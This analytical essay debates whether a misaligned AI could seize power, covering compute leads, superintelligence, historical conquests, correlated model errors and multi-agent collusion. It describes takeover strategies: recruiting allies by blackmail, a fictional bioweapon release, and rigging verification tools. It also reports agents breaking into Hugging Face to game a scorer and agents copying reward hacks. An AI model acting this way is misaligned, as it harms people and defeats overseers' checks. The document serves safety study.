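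A lag in algorithms can be converted into an amount of computing power. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer whose algorithms are six months behind needs about 2.4 times as much computing power to match the leader, and one three months behind needs about 1.6 times as much. Rich rivals can afford that. But if efficiency improved fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, a developer six months behind would need about seven times as much. This is a problem for Barak's proposal to measure the contest in compute, since defenders with twice the attackers' chips could still be weaker if their algorithms were six months behind.

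The balance of computing power between companies is shifting. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic's spending would rise by about a third each year relative to OpenAI's, so a decisive lead would develop slowly.

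Followers can also copy the leader, an advantage that the growth formulas leave out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein trace the idea that the frontrunner faces a "headwind" to *Superintelligence*, and leaks and theft would be one source of it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) notes that companies obeying a limit on training would keep discovering improvements they could not use, and that rivals could steal these. But a company that broke the limit could also apply the accumulated improvements all at once, which would resemble the sudden jump that worries Buterin.

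### Three months or six?

In July 2025 two forecasters disagreed over how large a lead is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, was replying to a post in which Buterin argued that defences could defeat the misaligned AI in that scenario. Buterin reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

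Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could prepare against any particular attack. But he feared that aligned AIs six months behind would lose during a fast takeoff, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself.

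He added that at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI. He thought this unlikely, because he expected the work of making an AI safe to set a careful company back by more than three months. A company that did this work would therefore fall too far behind to meet his other condition. Barak's requirement of complete domination is even stricter, since aligned AIs that came a close second would not meet it.

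Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, since it would take years to build enough physical infrastructure for a takeover. In terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, he was claiming that attack time is long. If the leader needs three years to build factories and robots, a rival six months behind has two and a half years to prepare a defence. Davidson argued from this against merging all development into one project, because the world might be safe even if only one of several laboratories solved alignment.

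His reply works well against an AI that has to build its own army, but less well against one that gains control of things that already exist. Kokotajlo suggests that the first superintelligence might prevent rivals from arising by arranging a merger through political manoeuvring or by selling better products until other companies went bankrupt, neither of which requires a new factory. A leader could also act while its rivals were still planning their defences. Whether greater intelligence would be enough to win that way is a separate question from how long the lead is.

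Neither of them derives the figure of three or six months from data. Both figures depend on an imagined takeoff, and if takeoff took ten years instead of one, Kokotajlo would presumably worry less about a lead of either length.

### A company or a country

The leader might be an organisation with a perfectly obedient AI. Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have vastly more powerful AI than anyone else. Governments that relied on AI for policing and defence would then depend on that company. If the company were Anthropic, she writes, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

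Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time for safety. She is more interested in legally requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would check that companies complied. Requiring companies to sell access would directly shorten the lag, because rivals and governments could use the same AI as the leader, but it would also give attackers access sooner.

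A country could also pull ahead more slowly, without attacking anyone. Forethought has argued that one country might outgrow the rest of the world if AI and robots built more AI and robots at an accelerating rate. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output. If it grew by 30 per cent a year and everyone else by 3 per cent, it would produce 90 per cent of the total after about 14 years and 99 per cent after about 25. If it grew by 100 per cent a year instead, it would pass 90 per cent in about five years.

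These figures assume that nobody copies the leader. If the other countries also began growing by 30 per cent a year six months later, the leader's output relative to theirs would rise by only about 12 per cent and then stay there. Britain industrialised first but never made much more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, because other countries learned to do the same. To do better, an AI leader would have to keep its methods secret, control the supply of chips, or grow faster and faster so that a short lead was enough.

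### How often does one side hold most of the power?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, by contrast, thinks people should start by assigning a low probability to a single AI gaining the power to take over the world, and should want specific evidence before raising it. His reason is that although wealth is spread very unevenly among people, revenue among companies and power among states, a single person, company or state rarely holds more than about 80 per cent of the total. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent.

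This is a reasonable starting point, and it fits how close today's developers are to one another. But most of the cases behind it come from periods when rivals could copy one another and no technology directly improved the ability to invent more technology. The sample also looks different if one counts groups instead of single agents. No European state ever ruled the world, but several conquered most of Africa and the Americas between them. It didn't matter much to the people they conquered that these states were also competing with one another.

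Barnett adds that an AI able to take over might still prefer to trade. War wastes resources and might fail, while an AI could grow very rich under existing laws. This argument is strongest when the sides are fairly evenly matched. As the gap widens, conquest takes fewer resources and becomes less risky, though Barnett points out that a very powerful AI would also have less to fear from people and so less reason to defeat them. A leader may therefore have a decisive advantage without using it.

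### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, would not agree to the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Four years is a long lead by the standards of the AI industry, so the case seems to support Barnett.

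The lead was probably never decisive, though. The United States had only 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. Destroying cities would not have stopped the Soviet army, which could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. American voters also wanted their soldiers home. Some people did favour using the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, but the US government never adopted the idea.

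A misaligned AI might not share that reluctance. It could also grow stronger much faster, since copying a program takes minutes if there are computers to run it on, whereas each early bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium from enormous factories. Owning an atomic bomb also did not help anyone design the next one, so the American lead did not tend to grow.

Other features of the case also favour followers in AI. Spies gave the Soviet Union the American design, and its first bomb was a close copy. American intelligence analysts had thought a Soviet test was most likely in 1953, so the United States expected its lead to last about twice as long as it did. An AI developer could likewise overestimate how long it will stay ahead, but an outside government could just as easily underestimate how far ahead the developer already is.

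## Could a far more intelligent system defeat everyone else?

Suppose one misaligned system has become far more intelligent than every human expert and every rival AI, while its opponents still own most of the world's factories, weapons and money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are confident that the system would win. Sceptics answer that the system would need much more than intelligence to win, and that the rest would be slow or expensive to get.

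### What intelligence cannot speed up

Dean Ball makes the sceptical case in *2023*, a 2026 essay named after the year in which he formed his views. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. But he argues that no amount of intelligence, which he defines as the ability to find patterns in data, can replace knowledge. He doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would grow up to invent modern science.

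Ball argues that some processes are impossible to predict faster than they happen. He imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. Nobody could work out from a map exactly where every river and lake will be 50 years later, because the calculation would take at least as long as the water takes to form them. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*, and Ball thinks it can arise when dealing with any complex system, such as a cell or an economy.

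A related limit applies wherever small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, a forecaster with measurements a thousand times more accurate can predict only about 20 days further ahead, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

Knowledge is also scattered. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what the company knows, and nobody has written down the rest, because it exists only in how thousands of employees work together. New knowledge usually comes from experiments, which take time and money.

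Ball thinks these obstacles would together stop a takeover, though no single one would. An AI would have to raise capital, manage unpredictable systems, uncover secrets and get past human oversight. He concludes that a misaligned superintelligence would fail even if nobody had built safeguards against it, though he expects criminals and other malicious users of AI to do serious harm.

How strong this argument is depends on whether the attacker can try again. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has an 11 per cent chance. If the attacker gets two independent attempts at each step, each step's chance rises to 96 per cent and the whole plan's to 66 per cent. An AI could probably repeat a failed attempt to rent servers under a false name, but a failed coup would put everyone on guard against another.

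Ball also says he would change his mind and support a ban on AI development if an AI could go almost overnight from today's knowledge to building machines out of individual molecules, as Yudkowsky has suggested it could. He attributes to Yudkowsky the claim that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple. Yudkowsky's original wording, which a reader quotes on the newsletter Understanding AI, is a little more modest. He wrote in 2008 that by the third frame the system would be considering relativity as one hypothesis, perhaps not the leading one.

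### Better than the opponents

A commenter under Ball's essay replied that predicting every river is far harder than taking over the world. People can't predict every river either, yet they run an economy and build the complicated machines that print advanced chips. The commenter agreed that an AI that couldn't do all the work an economy needs would be unlikely to take over, because it couldn't keep itself running afterwards. On this view, Ball has to show that AI will stop improving before it can do that work, which his river example doesn't do.

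This is a good reply, because unpredictability hampers defenders too. It probably hampers attackers more, since a long plan has more ways to go wrong than a policy of keeping things as they are. But an attacker can often control a process without predicting it. An engineer can dig a channel to send a river through a certain valley without predicting where it would otherwise flow. Fusion researchers can't predict exactly how hot plasma will move, so they measure and correct it many times a second. The discussion on Understanding AI describes such control systems as not very smart but very fast. Fast correction requires fast feedback, though, and feedback from wars and elections is slow.

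Secret knowledge can be bought or stolen. Liang Mong-song, once a senior researcher at TSMC, worked for Samsung before joining the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2017. Within five years SMIC was making much more advanced chips, although it remained behind TSMC, partly because export controls kept it from getting the best equipment. One well-chosen recruit can therefore bring a lot of a company's knowledge, but not all of it, and using it still takes years. An AI might get this knowledge more easily if TSMC used it in every department, where it could observe how the employees' knowledge fits together. It also might not need to make chips until it had used up the existing ones.

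Yudkowsky and Soares concede that experiments take time. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, which makes the trip only 2.5 times as fast. No car could make it more than three times as fast, because the shopping still takes an hour.

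They think a fast thinker would find ways to shorten the remaining hour. It could replace some tests with simulation, run others in parallel, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which was due to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers used better methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. The example shows that clever people can ease a bottleneck, but also that doing so may take them a long time, since the whole project took only 13 per cent less time than planned.

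In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that machine superintelligences could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an AI could do 27 years of thinking during a one-day experiment. It would surely design the next experiment better than a human team, and might need far fewer experiments. But if the answer depends on a quantity that nobody has measured, the AI would still have to wait for the measurement.

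### Intelligence and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, not intelligence, because the danger depends on power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another such tool, so an AI should be compared with people who use AI. They doubt that an AI would be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

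They admit chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They expect few real tasks to be like that, and they make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human experts are already close to the limit in both fields, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They also consider existing tests of persuasion too easy. One measured whether an AI could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

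If they are right, people can prevent a takeover without making AI less capable, by giving each system access only to what its task requires and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect companies to do much of this because a poorly controlled AI makes mistakes that cost them money.

The weak point is that an AI that makes few mistakes will be given more power, and a misaligned AI may make very few until it is ready to act. Ball himself imagines a future version of Claude so embedded in American infrastructure that people can hardly picture life without it. An AI in that position would already be running the power stations, so it wouldn't have to seize them. This also weakens his argument about the number of steps. If customers have already completed six of the ten steps for the AI, and it has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of the remaining four, its chance of success is 41 per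 cent instead of 11 per cent.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computing power to run many copies. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that such an AI arrives around 2036, he calculates that this computing power could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

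The number of copies that could run for a year is the total computation used in training divided by what one copy uses in a year. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, that is about 300 million copies, which fits Karnofsky's estimate. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be enough for only about 30,000 such copies, the workforce of a large company. The real number could be much higher, because a copy may need less computing power than this and developers own many chips besides those they use for training.

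Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He argues that the AIs could stop people from switching off their servers by recruiting human allies with money, lies, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment after the takeover. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human-owned property.

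Money may not be hard for an AI to get. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) repeats the book's example of Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked its audience for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. But a human developer set up and supervised the account, so the case is better evidence that people will give money to an AI than that an AI can spend it unobserved.

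Electricity limits how many copies could hide. If each copy needs 100 watts, 300 million copies need 30 gigawatts, about as much as 30 large nuclear reactors produce. A secret site drawing 30 megawatts, about as much as a sizeable data centre, could run 300,000 copies. They would still be a formidable organisation, but they would lack the advantage in numbers that Karnofsky's argument relies on. They would have that advantage only if most of the copies that people run openly joined them, and whether that would happen is a separate question.

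### A method nobody can foresee

According to AI Frontiers' summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can be confident a superintelligence would win without knowing what it would do. They distinguish "easy calls" about how things will end from "hard calls" about how they will get there. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat a human player, but predicting its moves would require playing as well as Stockfish. They apply the same argument to an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius, because it could copy itself at once, think faster and work without rest.

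Chess also suggests that having more players doesn't make up for having less skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in under a day and then easily beat the chess program Stockfish. Its author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters working together, even if they had a day for each move.

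But in chess, both sides start with equal pieces, know the whole position and agree on the rules. A player with only a king can't win, however brilliant, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Skill can make up for some missing material but not all of it, and an AI that enters a conflict without an army or land starts at a large material disadvantage.

A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* adds that in an uncertain world, greater intelligence helps only on average and over a long time, so it might not decide a single struggle for control of the world. A player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game has about a 98 per cent chance of winning a match of 101 games. The commenter's point is therefore stronger if a takeover is a single gamble. If it consists of hundreds of small contests over money, votes and computer systems, a modest advantage in each could make overall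 victory nearly certain.

The claim that a far more intelligent system would win is hard to refute if it names no method. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an annotated copy of the AI start-up Mechanize's reply to the book, takes its title from this complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disproving one plan leaves others. But people trust Stockfish to win because they have watched it win thousands of games, and there is no comparable record of AIs fighting civilisations. Our failure to imagine a winning method is weak evidence against its existence and no evidence for it.

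If AI became superhuman at science but, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, stayed level with human experts at forecasting and persuasion, its advantage in politics and war would be smaller than the chess comparison implies. Researchers could measure how large a handicap a stronger AI can overcome by running complex strategy games in which it starts with far fewer resources. Defenders can rule out whole groups of plans, including ones they haven't thought of, by finding something that all those plans require, such as a secure supply of electricity.

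### The bioweapon in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 as a detailed story partly to avoid being accused of vagueness. They admit that predicting a far more intelligent AI's strategy is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but they thought the exercise would be worth little if they said only that the AI would find a way. In the darker of the story's two endings, a misaligned American AI spends 2027 and 2028 winning the trust of officials. They stress that this part of the story would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

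By the end of 2028, factories run by the AI are building a million robots a month. In 2029 the American AI and its Chinese rival merge into a single system, Consensus-1, under a supposed peace treaty. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides people are in its way. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

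In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that only one side in this scenario seems to benefit from the new technology. Most diseases are curable by 2029 in the scenario, so he thinks people in 2030 should also have far better protection against infection. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant tests that tell infected people to isolate could reduce it threefold, and stronger immune defences could reduce it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Constant monitoring of the air for unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it hard for a bioweapon to spread unnoticed.

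Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an *R* of about 15 where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower this to 0.83. Each person infected in the original release would then lead to about six cases, including their own (1/(1 − 0.83)). To reach eight billion people, the attacker would have to infect more than a billion directly, far more than a dozen releases would infect. But Buterin's estimate ranges from 10-fold to 20-fold, and a 10-fold reduction would leave an *R* of 1.5, so the disease would still spread widely.

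Buterin grants that such a war would be extremely dangerous, and that his argument doesn't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure could still deter an AI that already has a strong position. Suppose that position is worth 80 to the AI, complete control is worth 100 and a failed attack leaves it with nothing. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. The argument works well against Consensus-1, which has almost everything it wants before it attacks. But an AI that expects its owners to replace it next month has nothing to lose and might attack at much worse odds.

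In his reply, Kokotajlo conceded that reality would probably be less tidy than the story, which its authors had kept short and simple, and that he could imagine "a messy war" instead of a single clean strike. He still thought that humanity's prospects would be grim if the first superintelligence was misaligned and had the trust of both its developer and the US government, because it would then have both more skill and a stronger position than its opponents.

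That second advantage matters more than the biology. Buterin states three conditions for his defences to work: the AI must not control local security forces, must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and must not control what people read and believe. In the story, Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media before it releases anything, and everyone knows that people would lose a fight. Buterin has therefore shown that the weapon would be a poor way to defeat a well-defended world, but AI 2027 has Consensus-1 use it against a world that has already surrendered its defences. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of the story that says who builds the defences and when, and predicted that he would find it difficult. Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, complained that defences rarely arrive first in practice. For example, nobody had built an AI to talk people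 out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the best-known cases of tiny forces defeating empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, while an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. The Spaniards seized him in a surprise attack, killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants and lost none of their own men.

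The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had steel, horses and guns, and they knew more about their opponents than their opponents knew about them. Pizarro could follow Cortés's example of taking a ruler hostage, whereas Atahualpa seems to have known almost nothing about Spanish methods. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power. But it doesn't show that defenders would be safe, because a superintelligence might also have better technology and information.

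| What happened | Which side it helps in the debate about AI |
|---|---|
| Pizarro captured Atahualpa despite the army nearby | Those who fear a takeover: superior numbers don't help defenders who are taken by surprise |
| The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men | Sceptics: better weapons and a bold plan weren't enough. But he came back and won |
| Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, many from Tlaxcala, fought for Cortés | Both: he couldn't have won alone, but he didn't have to |
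| Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan before the final siege | Sceptics, since he hadn't planned it. An AI could plan an epidemic |
| The Inca had just fought a civil war | Those who fear a takeover, if the world is similarly divided. Sceptics, if it can unite |
| The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and held off Spain for centuries | Sceptics: defenders who survive the first attacks can learn |

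Cortés's allies are the most important part of the comparison. Tlaxcala was an old enemy of the Aztecs and joined Cortés for its own reasons, much as Karnofsky expects some people to help an AI in return for money or a promise of good treatment. The Tlaxcalans received privileges that their neighbours didn't, but they became subjects of Spain. In a divided world, an AI might find many such partners, each believing it was using the AI against a more familiar rival.

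People also remember these two expeditions because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led an expedition to Florida in 1528. About 300 of his men marched inland with the same kinds of weapons, and only four reached Mexico, eight years later. They had found no rich empire with a ruler to capture and no powerful allies, and they soon ran out of food. A fair estimate of how often small, technologically superior forces win would include Narváez, and would be much lower than one based on Cortés and Pizarro alone.

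In Peru, resistance came too late. Manco Inca, a son of an earlier emperor, at first cooperated with Pizarro, who had him crowned in 1533. Spanish rule led him to rebel in 1536, and he besieged Cusco with an army that vastly outnumbered the about 190 Spaniards there. But the Spaniards had horses, fortified positions and, by then, thousands of Indigenous allies, and held out until reinforcements came. Manco's prospects would have been much better in 1532, when Pizarro had 168 men and hardly any local support, but few people in Peru then had reason to think the strangers were the main danger.

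## Would AI systems check one another or fail together?

Karnofsky's reply to Byrnes relies on loyal AIs greatly outnumbering hostile ones, but a loyal majority protects people only if its members don't all fail at once. Suppose a hundred AI guards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, about ten will fail, and the chance that at least half fail is less than one in a billion billion. If the guards are copies of one system and share its flaws, the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 90 per cent chance that none fail and a 10 per cent chance that all do.

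Defenders with a large enough lead can withstand losing a tenth of their systems to the other side, but a one-in-ten chance of losing every system is an unacceptable risk. Adding more systems doesn't solve this problem, because if there is a 1 per cent chance that they all have the same fatal flaw, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 per cent, however many there are.

### Why failures might be shared

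Police officers differ in their upbringing, debts, friends and beliefs, so a bribe or an ideology that sways one officer won't sway most of the others. A developer may run millions of copies of an AI model, all with identical parameters. Different instructions can make the copies behave differently, but they all share any flaw introduced in training.

Using models from several developers should help, though people disagree about how much. One commenter on Barak's Windows on Theory post argued that if developers fail to align their AIs, the AIs will all go wrong for the same reason. Another expected models from the same company to have similar values, but models from different companies to have drastically different ones.

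Only a few developers lead the field, and they train on much of the same public text. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, the AI researcher Abram Demski shared Amodei's worry that developers use similar methods, and also worried that they use similar data. He thought even hundreds of companies might not provide enough variety, and added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another.

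### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

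Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. (A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that they move together exactly.) The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Spiro measures error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, which is a real shared bias.

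Shared errors limit how much a vote among AI models can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, so they could outvote those that were right.

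*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula that shows how much correlation affects the chance that two guards both fail. If they fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, that chance is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). For two guards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, it is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

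| Correlation between the guards' failures | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10% |

Gorbett and colleagues gave true and false claims to 15 open-weight models from five families and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with a second way of reading the verdicts, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share varied much more with the models' accuracy, ranging from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs. For someone choosing an AI to monitor another, accuracy therefore matters more than a different maker.

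The results of these studies bear more directly on monitoring than on loyalty, since an AI that checks another's work will tend to miss the problems that both misjudge. None of the studies measured loyalty, and two models that get the same Colombian statute wrong needn't both be inclined to betray their users.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that could have checked one another instead broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

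METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 had this as their main motive, while about 30 were mostly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. An AI classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

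The agents did very little to restrain one another. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned that its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". But one agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

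Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, even though each agent had its own task and score. If agents will make sacrifices for others they met a few hours earlier, separate rewards are a weak safeguard against collusion.

This is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can organise themselves without instructions, but much weaker evidence that AIs would unite against humanity. The agents came from one developer and had similar tasks, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people rather than from automatic checks. The 90 per cent figure also describes agents already in a group devoted largely to cheating. Nobody had told any of them to guard against the others, so the case doesn't show how agents assigned to do so would behave.

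Two details bear on how well people could contain a worse attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Ordinary security therefore ended only part of the attack, and the rest may have ended by luck. The investigators also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They acknowledged that they would have struggled to tell whether the model was misleading them.

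### How cheating spreads

Agents can also fail together without a common plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated.

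Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, in which programs that had passed were marked as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labelled accepted, but rejecting it didn't always stop them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

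Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When 64 honest agents in each network posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when those 64 stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning about a cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

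These agents imitated one another without forming an alliance, and they gained nothing from their neighbours' cheating. But a developer that tested them one at a time would have badly underestimated how many would fail together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the same point about real cases, noting that agents that seem safe individually may not be safe as a group. Anthropic warns that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

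The size of the effect probably depends on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems, and ran the first 14 experiments on a single OpenAI model. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

One result supports using a mix of different models as a defence. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so it would be unwise to rely on any one developer's models to resist copying them.

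### Would misaligned AIs divide the spoils?

Superintelligent systems might ally deliberately. Lukas Finnveden, commenting in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains if there were no aligned one. Another commenter, GideonF, answered that one of them might do better by siding with people. If there were three AIs, each could expect a third of the future from an alliance, but people might offer one of them 80 per cent for defeating the other two.

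Even if the three AIs were certain to win together, one of them would do better to side with people if there were more than about a 42 per cent chance (33/80) that people would win and keep their promise. Finnveden agreed that an alliance of AIs was not inevitable, but he doubted that people would credibly offer so much.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought it a worse problem that people couldn't hold the AI to its side of the deal. In Ruthenis's view, the AI would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them, and if they asked it for tools to verify its good faith, it would rig the tools.

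Ruthenis's objection is convincing if the AI is far more intelligent than people and nobody can punish it afterwards. It is less convincing at an earlier stage, when people can still switch systems off and the deal can be much smaller. For example, a government could promise to keep running any AI that exposed a plot by others. The government would need a record of keeping such promises, which it could start building with today's systems.

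Misaligned AIs that worked together against people would also have to trust one another, because the strongest could turn on its partners once they had overpowered people. They might be better than people at establishing trust, for instance by inspecting each other's code. In the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese systems avoid the problem by merging into one.

### Do weaker powers unite against a rising one?

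States have often faced this choice between allies, and a long-standing theory of international relations predicts that weaker states will combine against any state that threatens to dominate them. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. Weaker powers sometimes combined, but they often failed to do so effectively, and one power repeatedly came to dominate the rest.

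In ancient China, the rivals of the state of Qin formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals. It conquered the six remaining rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Some Greek states helped Rome defeat Macedon, much as Tlaxcala helped Cortés, and later came under Roman control themselves.

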